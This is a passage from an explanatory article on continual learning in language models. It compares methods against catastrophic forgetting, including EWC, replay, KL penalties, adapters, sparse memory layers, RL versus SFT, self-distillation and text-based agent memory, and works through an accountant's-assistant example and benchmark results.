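The penalty grows as a weight moves away from its old value, and it grows faster for more important weights. To estimate a weight's importance, the developer usually computes the gradient of the old loss with respect to that weight on many batches of old data, squares each result, and averages the squares.

In the two-weight network, each weight has an importance of 1, if importance means how sharply A's loss curves when that weight alone changes. With λ = 1, training on task B minimises

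½(w₁ − 3)² + ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)²

The minimum is at (2, 1). There the network outputs 3 on task A, where the target is 2, and 2 on task B, where the target is 3, so its error is 1 on each task. Ordinary training gives an error of 2 on A and none on B. Raising λ to 3 moves the minimum to (1.5, 1), with an error of 0.5 on A and 1.5 on B. The two errors always add up to 2, so changing λ only shifts error from one task to the other.

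EWC misses the solution at (3, −1) because it treats each weight separately. It penalises raising w₁ and also penalises lowering w₂, although on task A the two changes cancel. A penalty that uses the whole Hessian takes this correlation into account:

½ΔwᵀHΔw = ½(Δw₁ + Δw₂)²

With this penalty, training on B lowers w₂ as it raises w₁ and reaches (3, −1), just as replay does. But the Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with a billion weights, that is 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. EWC stores only two extra numbers per weight.

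The usual estimate of importance can also fail. Once the two-weight network has learned task A, its error is zero, so both gradients and their squares are zero, and EWC would give no protection. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports this problem in a network that predicts how batteries wear out. When the researchers measured importance after training had converged, the penalty was only about one ten-thousandth of the main loss. They recommend measuring importance earlier.

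Importance scores may add little when the developer can use replay. Feng and colleagues replaced FOREVER's pull, which treats all weights alike, with one based on EWC's importance scores. Backward transfer was −3.0 with the scores and −2.8 without them, and the scores took extra computation and storage.

### Penalties on changing outputs

Very different weights can produce the same output, as (1, 1) and (3, −1) do on task A. A developer who cares about what the model does could therefore let the weights move freely and penalise changes in its outputs. Learning without Forgetting, a method by Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem from about the same time as EWC, does this in two steps:

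1. Before training, the developer runs the old model on the inputs of the new task and records its outputs.
2. During training, the model learns the correct answers to the new task, with a penalty for moving away from the recorded outputs.

This takes little compute and no old data, but it measures the old behaviour only on new inputs. In the two-weight network, the old model's output on task B is 1, while the target is 3. With equal weight on the old output and the target, training stops at (2, 1), the same point as EWC. Li and Hoiem gave each task its own output units, which avoids this direct conflict. But a hundred invoices provide little information about how an assistant translates French, so a penalty measured on invoices may not protect its French.

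Measuring the penalty on task A's input would lead training to (3, −1). Marek and colleagues do something similar for language models by penalising the KL divergence between the old and new models' predictions on replayed text.

To test this on a released model, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 Instruct, which has about a billion weights, on roughly 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Because instruction training had taught the model to answer requests, it was not obvious how to make it write a representative sample of its older knowledge. They gave it only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text like that used in pretraining, such as the title of a clinical trial, an account of Cinderella's origins, and some computer code.

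The KL penalty on this text almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. It worked equally well on text from another model's pretraining data, but ordinary next-word prediction training on that same data caused more forgetting than using no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that ordinary training made the model learn unfamiliar text, while the KL penalty only kept its predictions the same.

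Even on the model's own text, the KL penalty gives a more precise signal than ordinary training. If the old model would continue a sentence with "invoice" 60% of the time and "bill" 40%, a generated sample contains only one of those words. Ordinary training treats that word as the only right answer, while the KL penalty trains the new model to match both probabilities. But the developer has to run both the old and new models on the replayed text.

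A penalty on outputs also preserves mistakes and outdated rules. If the accountant's firm changes how it records leases, the old model's answers about leases are what the developer wants to change. The developer would have to keep such questions out of the replayed text or accept slower learning.

*Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make the new material less disruptive by adding to each training problem a general procedure that the model already uses, such as "rewrite the relation, isolate the variable, solve, and verify". After training on four areas of mathematics in turn, a Qwen model scored an average of 7.1 points below its best on earlier areas, compared with 42.4 points without the added procedures.

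That result is less impressive than it looks, because even with the new method, the Qwen model's final average on the four areas was 25.1%, slightly below the 26.3% it scored before any of this training. The method seems to have prevented most of the damage from a training run that went badly, which is still useful. On a Llama model, ordinary training caused a fall of only 4.4 points, and the new method reduced it to 4.1.

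### Adapters and unused directions

Training a separate adapter for each job leaves the original model and the earlier adapters unchanged. A single adapter gives less protection. In one experiment by Marek and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on mathematics with LoRA learned less and forgot more than one fine-tuned in the ordinary way.

A system with many adapters must choose the right one for each piece of work. Researchers often avoid this problem by labelling every test question with its task, but the accountant's work has no such labels. When a French supplier emails to dispute a late invoice, the assistant might need what it learned about French letters, about matching payments, or about year-end estimates.

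The accountant could pick the adapter herself, but this would be tedious, and she may not know which one holds the relevant lesson. The developer could train a small network to choose, but that network would have to learn about each new adapter without forgetting when to use the old ones. The system could also combine several adapters, but separately trained adapters may interfere with one another. A wrong choice would look the same to her as forgetting, because the assistant would fail at something it could do last week, even though the skill is intact.

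Another approach keeps one set of weights but confines each update to directions that earlier tasks don't use. Janetzky and colleagues describe one such method, gradient projection memory, which records the directions that matter to old tasks and removes them from each new update.

In the two-weight network, task A depends only on the direction (1, 1), because its output changes only when the sum of the weights changes. Training on task B pushes the weights in the direction (1, 0). The part of that push along A's direction is (½, ½). Removing it leaves (½, −½), which raises w₁ and lowers w₂ by the same amount. If the network starts at (1, 1) and makes only moves like this, its output on A stays at 2, and it solves B at (3, −1) without replaying any old examples.

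The main weakness of this approach is that the free directions run out. After tasks A and B, the two-weight network has none left, so it cannot learn anything more without getting worse at one of them. A large network has many more free directions, but each task uses some. The method also makes it hard to change what the network has already learned. If the accountant wants the assistant to treat a familiar supplier differently, the necessary update probably lies in a protected direction.

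### Sparse memory layers

Lin and colleagues also confine new learning to a small part of the model, but their system selects that part automatically for each lesson. They used a language model with 1.3 billion weights and replaced part of one of its 22 layers with a memory of a million slots, each holding a short list of trainable numbers. For each token, the model reads only the few slots that best match the text so far.

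Training every slot that the model reads still causes forgetting, because some slots help with grammar or other general skills. Lin and colleagues therefore update only the slots that are specific to the new material:

1. They run a batch of new text through the model and count how often it reads each slot.
2. They compare this with 1,000 batches of ordinary pretraining text, and give each slot the score

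   (its share of all reads in the new batch) × log((1,000 + 1) / (number of ordinary batches that use it + 1))

3. They update the highest-scoring slots, and leave all the other weights unchanged.

Suppose one slot accounts for 2% of the reads in the new batch and appears in all 1,000 ordinary batches. Its score is 0.02 × log(1) = 0, so training does not change it. Another slot accounts for 0.5% of the reads and appears in nine ordinary batches. With natural logarithms, it scores 0.005 × log(1,001 / 10), or about 0.023, and is far more likely to change.

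Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, updating 500 slots at each step. Its score on a separate set of general questions then fell by 11%. The score fell by 71% with LoRA and 89% with ordinary fine-tuning, although neither learned the new facts better. They used a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) for the memory method, which widened the gap, but the memory method still forgot less when all three used the same optimiser.

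This is strong evidence for facts, but facts are also the easiest thing to keep in a text file. Lin and colleagues want models to learn from mistakes and improve at skills such as coding, but they did not test this. Because the 1,000 ordinary batches stay the same, the method's scores protect slots that the model used before release, but not slots that hold facts it has learned since. If every fact needed 500 slots of its own, 2,000 facts would fill the memory.

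A developer would also need a model that has memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) partly meets this need by adding them to already pretrained models. It reports that a model trained this way learned quickly and forgot little, while a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning learned less and became much worse at mathematical reasoning.

### Comparing the methods

Feng and colleagues compared several of these methods on Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights. The table gives the average score at the end of two series of 15 tasks, with backward transfer in brackets. O-LoRA keeps each new adapter at right angles to the earlier ones, and MoELoRA combines several adapters.

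| Method | Long mixed series | Text-generation series |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.0 (−17.5) | 8.2 (−27.4) |
| EWC | 44.8 (−13.8) | 32.9 (−18.6) |
| O-LoRA | 54.1 (−12.4) | 23.7 (−17.5) |
| MoELoRA | 35.3 (−13.6) | 25.7 (−11.3) |
| Simple mixed replay | 65.1 (−11.4) | 34.6 (−14.1) |
| FOREVER | 69.4 (−5.0) | 42.1 (−2.9) |
| Training on all tasks together | 77.8 | 48.2 |

Simple replay achieved higher final scores than any method that stored no examples, though it reused 2% of the old data. FOREVER scored higher still, but remained six to eight points below training on all the data together. A developer who can keep or generate old examples should probably start with replay and add other protection where it helps. However, the comparison used a small model and did not include sparse memory layers or Marek and colleagues' KL penalty.

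There is also some evidence from industry. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations over five years. A model that predicts when machines need maintenance must learn each new configuration while the factory still makes the old ones. The machines generate too much sensor data for the company to store it all and retrain from scratch each time.

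Continual-learning methods predicted better than the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. Indicators related to maintenance cost were more than 40% lower. Feuerriegel combined continual learning with robust optimisation, a way of finding decisions that still work when predictions are somewhat wrong, so protection from forgetting may explain only part of the saving. The factory is also an easier case than the accountant's office, because every configuration requires the same kind of prediction.

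## Can a model learn from demonstrations without forgetting?

Developers usually teach a model from demonstrations with SFT. Suppose the accountant investigates an unexplained bank charge by reading the firm's contract with the bank, which the assistant would have done one time in fifty. SFT pushes the assistant hard towards reading contracts, even if it already had another method that works. RL seems to cause less forgetting, so researchers have drawn on it to look for less disruptive ways to teach the same lesson.

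### Forgetting after SFT and after RL

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion weights to do mathematics, answer chemistry questions or use software tools, and a robot model to pick up a can. In RL, the reward depended only on whether an attempt succeeded. Training settings affect both learning and forgetting, so the researchers trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. With RL, scores on tests of older skills barely changed as the new skill improved. With SFT, those scores fell substantially for the same improvement, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

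The researchers needed many more training runs to find out what predicts forgetting, so they built a small version of the problem. They trained a network to recognise items of clothing and to label handwritten digits, counting any even label as correct for an even digit and any odd label as correct for an odd digit. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Because each digit had several correct labels, SFT and RL could reach the same accuracy with different outputs.

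The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digits, predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. The size of the weight changes predicted forgetting less well, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58, depending on the measure. In the language models, KL divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71.

The researchers could also calculate which correct labels would change the small network least. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network did about as well as RL. So in this experiment, forgetting depended on which outputs the network learned to produce, and the algorithm mattered only because it affected those outputs.

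A small calculation shows why RL tends to end up close to the original policy. Suppose the assistant handles the bank charge by asking the bank with probability 0.30, reading the contract with probability 0.02, or posting the charge to miscellaneous expenses with probability 0.68. The first two are right. If the developer collects many attempts and trains only on the right ones, the target policy asks the bank with probability 0.30 / 0.32 ≈ 0.94 and reads the contract with probability 0.06. Its KL divergence from the original policy, KL(new ‖ old), is ln(1 / 0.32) ≈ 1.14 nats. For SFT on the accountant's demonstration, the target policy reads the contract every time, and the divergence is ln(1 / 0.02) ≈ 3.91 nats.

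Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no always-correct policy is closer to the original model than the first target. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that RL with a right-or-wrong score converges to the closest such policy. The proofs use KL in the opposite direction from the one that predicted forgetting best, but in the digit experiment the two directions did almost equally well (0.93 and 0.96). The researchers don't know why a larger divergence on a new task would damage old skills, and they did not test the largest models.

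### Agreement about the data, disagreement about KL

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage for RL in models with up to 8 billion weights. In the most extreme case, they trained Llama 3.1 on a general-knowledge test. SFT on answers from a much larger model raised its score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 38.5 points. RL raised the score by 14.6 points without lowering that average.

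They then changed one part of RL at a time. Removing the usual penalty for moving away from the original model made little difference in most cases. Models trained with a simpler RL algorithm learned less but forgot similarly little. They concluded that on-policy data was the main protection against forgetting, which agrees with *RL's Razor*. SFT could also benefit if the model generated fresh answers at the start of each pass through the training material and trained on the correct ones.

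But KL divergence predicted forgetting less well in their experiments, with a correlation of 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27). One small Llama model had a smaller KL divergence after training on its own answers than after training on the larger model's, yet it lost more points on other tasks (34.6 versus 28.9).

That result is hard to reconcile with *RL's Razor* for another reason. The original model's own correct answers are the closest target available, at 1.14 nats in the example above, yet training on them still caused severe forgetting. The training steps may have been so large that the model overshot the target. Chen and colleagues did find that a lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, though the model then learned less.

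In their own explanation, the model's outputs form two humps of probability, one for old behaviour and one for new. SFT first stretches the new hump to cover the demonstrations, then takes probability away from the old one. RL moves the new hump and leaves the old one in place. In their simulation, RL also began to forget when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did. When a single hump represented both old and new behaviour, SFT forgot slightly less than RL.

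*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that the simulation favours RL. SFT's target contained only the new behaviour, while RL's target also contained the old behaviour. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that RL of this kind puts very little pressure on old behaviour that is well separated from the new, but the RL target in that proof also includes the old behaviour. These results show how RL could protect old skills, but not how much of the protection comes from on-policy data.

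### Self-distillation: one model as teacher and student

RL needs a score, and the accountant's demonstrations don't come with one. Inverse RL tries to work out a score from her behaviour, but many scores fit. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, propose a way round this called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the probabilities that another model, the teacher, gives to each next token. In SDFT the teacher is the same model with the demonstration added to its input:

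1. The developer takes a task x and an expert's demonstration c of how to do it.
2. The student receives only the task and writes its own answer, y.
3. The teacher receives the task, the demonstration and an instruction to answer in its own way. The software then runs it over the student's answer and records which next token it would have favoured at each point.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
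5. The teacher's weights move a small step towards the student's, so that the teacher improves too.

The loss is the KL divergence between the two:

L(θ) = KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c) )

Here π_θ(· | x) is the student's policy, and π(· | x, c) is the teacher's. Suppose the student has written "The supplier has not billed us yet, so we should" and gives "wait" a probability of 0.8 and "estimate" 0.2. The teacher, which also has the accountant's December entry in its input, gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss at this point is 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.9) ≈ 1.36 nats, and training shifts the student towards "estimate". In practice, the researchers got better results with the two policies swapped in the formula, still using text the student had written. As in DAgger, the student gets guidance in the situations it reaches itself.

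The method rests on an assumption about in-context learning. If RL includes a penalty for moving away from the current policy, mathematicians know the form of the best new policy. It is the current policy with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Turned around, this means that anyone who had the best new policy could recover the reward by comparing the two policies. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the model with a demonstration in its input is close to that best policy. The implied reward for an answer is then

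r(y) = log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x)

so an answer scores well if the demonstration makes it more likely. For this to work, the teacher has to be right and also stay close to the original model. A teacher that simply copied the demonstration would fail the second condition.

The researchers checked both conditions on a test in which a model must choose the right software tool and fill in its settings. The model got 42% right unaided and 100% with the demonstrations. The perfect score is less impressive because the input included a correct tool call. The researchers also read 50 of the teacher's chains of reasoning and found all of them valid, which is more reassuring. The teacher was 0.68 nats from the original model, compared with 1.26 nats for a model trained by SFT on the same demonstrations.

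### What SDFT achieved

In one experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues taught a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its training data ended. They tested it on direct questions and on indirect ones, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
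| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| No training, right article in the input | 91% | 100% |

In another experiment, a single model was trained on chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions in turn. With SDFT, it improved at each task and kept the earlier skills, whereas with SFT, its score on each task dropped once it started training on the next.

SDFT also helped when the demonstrations left out the reasoning, as recordings of people at work usually do. The researchers trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, on medical questions with only brief answers. SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and made its responses almost 30% shorter. SDFT raised its accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7% and made its responses only 9% shorter.

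The teacher accounted for only part of these gains. When the researchers trained the student on answers the same teacher had written in advance, the student did better than with ordinary SFT but worse than with SDFT.

SDFT needs a model that can make good use of a demonstration. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-weight model, four points better with 7 billion weights and seven points better with 14 billion. SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long, because the student has to write an answer to every training question. Students also picked up odd habits, such as starting answers with "Based on the text..." when they had no text. Ignoring the first few tokens during training mostly fixed this. SDFT struggled with larger changes of style, such as teaching a model to write out its reasoning for the first time.

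### A teacher that already knows the answer

SDFT succeeded on medical questions with models that reason at length, but in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found that a closely related method made such models worse at mathematics. They trained five of these models with a teacher that had the full solution in its input, and all five then scored lower on three sets of competition problems. The smallest model fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, while an Olmo model fell only from 61.2% to 60.4%.

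To isolate the cause, they trained the smallest model with a larger teacher. The student's score rose to 39.2% when the teacher wasn't given the solution, but fell to 35.0% when it was. Training was on-policy in both cases, so the harm came from giving the teacher the solution.

A model working on a hard problem often needs to check its reasoning, writing "wait" or "but" before going back and trying something else. Because a teacher model has the solution in its input, it gives these words a low probability, even where they would have led the student to the right answer. After training with the better-informed larger teacher, the student wrote "wait" 2.5 times per thousand tokens, down from 3.9. The self-taught models did as well as before or better when limited to short answers, but did worse when allowed long ones. Kaur and colleagues note that they have not proved that the drop in expressions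 of doubt caused the lower scores.

Kaur and colleagues' results contradict the medical experiment less than they seem to. The medical demonstrations were brief, and Kaur and colleagues found that giving the teacher only the final answer did much less damage than giving it the full solution. They note that Cursor's Composer 2.5 uses a short hint in the same way. They did not test whether their models forgot other skills, so their findings are evidence against self-distillation as a way to learn hard reasoning, but weaker evidence about whether it protects against forgetting.

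### When on-policy training forgets

Several papers from 2026 tested forgetting directly. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, using self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). In SDPO, the teacher's extra input is feedback or a solution, rather than the expert demonstration used in SDFT. The model learned the first tasks faster with SDPO than with GRPO, a common RL method. But its score on competition mathematics, which had risen from 33% to 56%, fell to 34% by the end of the sequence. Its score on tool use ended at 10%, down from 49% before any training. With GRPO, the model finished above its starting point in every category.

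In a version where the teacher's weights moved 5% of the way towards the student's at every step, the model collapsed during the third task and scored close to zero from then on. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which the student copies a quirk from the teacher, the teacher's weights move towards the student's, and the next round of training strengthens the quirk. Shenfeld and colleagues had seen a similar instability when they used the current student as its own teacher, so they updated the teacher gradually. When Wang and colleagues updated the teacher only every ten steps, training on mathematics alone became much more stable.

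The choice of teacher matters in other ways too. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *OPDArena*, trained base models on mathematics and tested them on seven other benchmarks. The table shows the changes in percentage points for two of the models:

| Training method | Qwen2.5 7B: mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B: other tests | Qwen3 8B: mathematics | Qwen3 8B: other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on worked solutions | +9.8 | −4.5 | +16.0 | −2.8 |
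| RL | +6.5 | +0.2 | +14.1 | +0.8 |
| Distillation from its own RL-trained version | +6.2 | −0.2 | +14.2 | +0.8 |
| Distillation from its own SFT-trained version | +2.2 | −2.7 | +13.0 | −4.1 |
| Distillation from its original version with the solution in view | −0.6 | −0.5 | −3.0 | −0.1 |

All three kinds of distillation trained the student on text it had written, yet the Qwen3 student forgot more when it learned from an SFT-trained teacher than it would have with SFT itself. So on-policy data does not protect a model from a teacher that has already forgotten. The method in the last row, which is the closest to SDFT, caused little forgetting but also produced no learning. These were base models, which may make poor use of a solution in their input, and the teacher stayed frozen, which Shenfeld and colleagues had found to work less well.

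Models trained with RL can also forget a good deal over a sequence of tasks. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier studies had used old tests that the models might have seen in pretraining. They instead chose five sets of questions about images, all released in 2025, on subjects such as medical textbooks, navigation and financial charts, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each set in turn. With SFT, the model's average accuracy fell from 62.8% just after it learned each task to 40.3% at the end. With GRPO, it fell about half as much, from 59.3% to 48.5%. When they added a penalty to RL for changing the weights that earlier tasks had changed most, accuracy fell by only 2.4 points.

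In robotics, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) describes models that learned a sequence of tasks by RL and forgot little. The method combined a large pretrained model, a LoRA adapter and on-policy RL, and forgetting returned when the researchers removed any one of the three.

### Where to measure the change

Later work casts doubt on the KL finding, which was attractive because a developer could use it by measuring only the new task, without testing old skills. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that a larger divergence correlated with more forgetting on one set of new facts, but often with less on another. Each correlation came from only six models, so this evidence is weak on its own.

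Xu and colleagues measured how far each model's predictions had moved, both on mathematics and on the other tests, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. On mathematics, the Qwen2.5 model's predictions moved almost seven times as far after RL as after distillation from a larger base model. On the other tests, they moved about three times as far after distillation as after RL. The model kept its other skills after RL but lost 2.7 points on them after distillation. Across their models and methods, forgetting tracked changes in predictions on the other tests more consistently than changes on mathematics.

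There is also a mathematical reason to look at the old tasks. Luo and colleagues prove that the change in a model's average score on an old task is at most

B √(H × D / 2)

where D is the average KL divergence per token on that old task, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. If scores run from 0 to 1 and answers have up to 200 tokens, a divergence of 0.0001 limits the loss to 0.1. A divergence of 0.01 gives a limit of 1, which is no protection at all. No such guarantee holds for divergence on the new task, unless the two tasks are similar.

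This makes the developer's job harder, because they have to keep old material and measure how the model's performance on it changes. They could also train the model on that material again. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that replaying the model's own outputs, at 10% of the usual amount of data, improved backward transfer from −13.9 to −0.7.

### How much was SFT's fault?

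Shenfeld and colleagues compared SDFT with SFT using the settings that gave each method its best score on the new task. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that this choice made SFT look worse than it needs to. In the tool-use experiment, a lower learning rate and smaller batches of examples reduced SFT's score on the new task by one point but preserved nine points on older skills.

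They then searched, for each method, for the settings with the highest sum of new and old scores. The model was again a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5, and the third task was answering questions from the American bar exam.

| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss on older skills | SDFT: gain | SDFT: loss on older skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
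| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

On two of the three tasks, ordinary SFT did about as well as SDFT with a fraction of the compute. Joshi and colleagues also repeated the case in which Llama 3.1 had lost 38.5 points. With different settings, SFT matched RL's gain on the general-knowledge test with essentially no loss elsewhere. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but their models learned too little. Smaller batches may explain part of the difference, because they give the model more training steps from the same examples.

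This is a serious objection to the idea that on-policy training is what prevents forgetting. It applies less to *RL's Razor*, which compared SFT and RL across dozens of settings and still found a gap. SDFT also still did clearly better on the bar exam and tolerated a wider range of learning rates before it did serious damage. That tolerance would be useful in a system that updates itself often, since nobody can search for the best settings before every update.

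A developer also can't easily tell from the training run that the settings are wrong. Joshi and colleagues tracked how far the weights moved and how much the loss on the new task fell, but neither measure revealed the problem. Only testing old skills did. Three varied tests (general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests) led them to the same settings as the full set of nine.

### From expert answers to ordinary work

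All of these experiments used much cleaner demonstrations than an accountant would produce. For the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o write up to eight answers to each question and kept one that reached the correct result. They leave noisy or non-expert demonstrations and users' conversations to future work.

Like behavioural cloning, SDFT has no built-in protection against a bad demonstration. If the accountant's entry is wrong, the teacher assigns it a higher probability and the student learns to do the same. The implied reward measures only whether the demonstration makes an answer more likely. A strong model might detect an obvious error and not follow it, but nobody has measured how often that happens in SDFT.

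Complaints and edits are even harder to use, because they don't show the whole task done well. SDPO can learn from this feedback by including it in the teacher's input. But SDPO is also the method that forgot over a sequence of four tasks, and one version of it collapsed.

The supplier's phone call is a problem here too, because it leaves no trace on the screen. The teacher's input includes the accountant's changed estimate, but nothing in the student's input reveals it. Training would still push the student towards the teacher's figure. The likely result, similar to what Kaur and colleagues saw in mathematics, is an assistant that confidently enters a number when it should ask the accountant.

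## Does a system have to change its weights to learn on the job?

A one-line note could cover the supplier's phone call: "Before estimating this supplier's December bill, ask whether they have given us a figure." The accountant can write it in seconds, and the assistant can use it the same afternoon. The note doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't damage the model's French. Retraining the model for a lesson like this would be a lot of work for no benefit. It is less clear how much of her job the accountant could teach this way.

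### Ways of keeping lessons as text

A frozen model needs other software to store what it learns and put it back into its input. Developers call this software a harness. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) writes one round of such learning as

U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for everything the harness has stored, and e for the new experience. The update U replaces s with s′ and leaves θ unchanged.

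The simplest harness keeps the whole history in the model's input, which works until the input is full. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* puts the limit for Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old Google model, at about 2 million tokens, or 25 novels. A harness that saved a screenshot of office work every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens each, would produce about 58 million tokens in a 160-hour month. When the input fills up, harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex compact it, replacing older material with a summary.

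The agent can also write notes as it works and reread them later. If the notes grow too long, the harness can search them and retrieve only the few that seem relevant. The agent can save whole procedures too, each with a description of when to use it, and load one when a matching task comes up.

*CLIN* (2023), an early agent of this kind, played ScienceWorld, a simulated world with tasks such as growing a plant. After repeated attempts at the same task, it scored 23 points more than earlier agents that also reflected on their failures. Its memory raised its scores on first attempts at new tasks by 13 points, and further updates to the memory added 7 more.

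### From a recording to an instruction

Suppose the accountant records herself posting the December estimate. The log shows that she opened the supplier's account, looked up last December's bill, typed 4,000 into accrued expenses and dated the entry 31 December. Replaying those clicks next year would post the wrong amount. So a model rewrites the log as an instruction:

> If a supplier has not billed for December when the books close, estimate the bill from last December's. Post it to accrued expenses, dated 31 December. Reverse the entry when the invoice arrives.

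The rewriting involves guesses. She may have used last December's bill because December is always unusual, or because it was the first one she found. She may have meant the rule for this supplier only. Behavioural cloning would face the same ambiguity, but here she can read the guesses and cross out the wrong ones. She can also add the line about the phone call, which a recording of her screen would not contain. A trial run on last year's books, where she already knows the right entries, would catch some of the remaining mistakes.

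Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, built a check like this into an agent that repairs code. The agent keeps a new instruction only after execution tests, but an instruction learned from one family of tasks could still hurt performance on others. When the researchers grouped instructions by task family and retrieved each one only for tasks in its family, average performance rose from 0.713 to 0.816.

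In 27 further pairs of runs, filing by family beat a single shared memory by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055. The shared memory therefore did slightly worse than never updating at all. This is a form of interference, though no weights changed. The accountant's instruction is right for most clients but wrong for one who keeps cash-basis books, which don't record a bill until it is paid. Because the instruction is stored as text, she can fix the problem by moving a file.

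Stored examples carry a similar risk. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* reports that when a new task closely resembles one in memory, agents tend to produce something close to the stored output, including its mistakes. If the assistant saves its own finished entries as examples, it can base next year's estimate on a bad one.

### Continual Learning Bench

Measuring whether stored text makes an agent better is hard, because a strong model may do well on its tenth task without learning anything from the first nine. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) addressed this by running each system twice, once with its memory and once with the memory wiped before every problem.

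The benchmark has six sequences of 12 to 120 problems. They cover fixing software, mapping radio signals, estimating patients' survival, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting furniture sales. The problems in a sequence share hidden structure that a system can discover only by working on them. In the database sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have disguised names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may make 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

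The gain is the average reward with memory minus the average reward without it. To compare different kinds of task, Asawa and colleagues divide by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (r_memory − r_wiped) / (r_max − r_wiped)

If an agent needs 12 of its 15 queries without memory and 6 with it, its reward rises from 0.2 to 0.6. With a maximum reward of 1, the normalised gain is 0.4 / 0.8, or 50%.

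No system came close to that on average. The table gives the normalised gains from the paper and from Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard in late November 2026. "Full history" means plain in-context learning, with everything left in the input. The notepad holds notes that the model rewrites as it goes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE updates a playbook after each problem.

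| System | Model | Gain in the paper | Gain on the leaderboard | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 19.5% | $50 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
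| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning outperforms systems dedicated to managing memory. Their results support this for ACE and the notepad, but not for Mem0, which gained as much as or slightly more than the full history did with the same model. The margins of error are also wide (±9.1 points for the full history with GPT-5.4), and the notepad's gain with that model is twice as large on the leaderboard as in the paper. A safer conclusion is that nobody has yet shown that elaborate memory software is worth its cost on sequences this short.

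The number of problems matters because a few dozen mostly fit in a model's input. Within days, the accountant's assistant would have seen more than its input can hold. It would then need summaries, notes or retrieval, whether or not they work as well as keeping everything in the input.

Some systems kept early, incorrect conclusions despite feedback that their answers were wrong. Others relied too much on the latest problems and neglected older ones that had become relevant again. Asawa and colleagues also measured the gain on the first problem after each change of conditions, where only older lessons can help. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with its full history, showed almost no gain there, because they had adapted to each set of conditions without carrying much over to the next. On the survival estimates, no system learned much, apparently because spurious correlations in the individual studies misled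 them.

### Newer models and other tests

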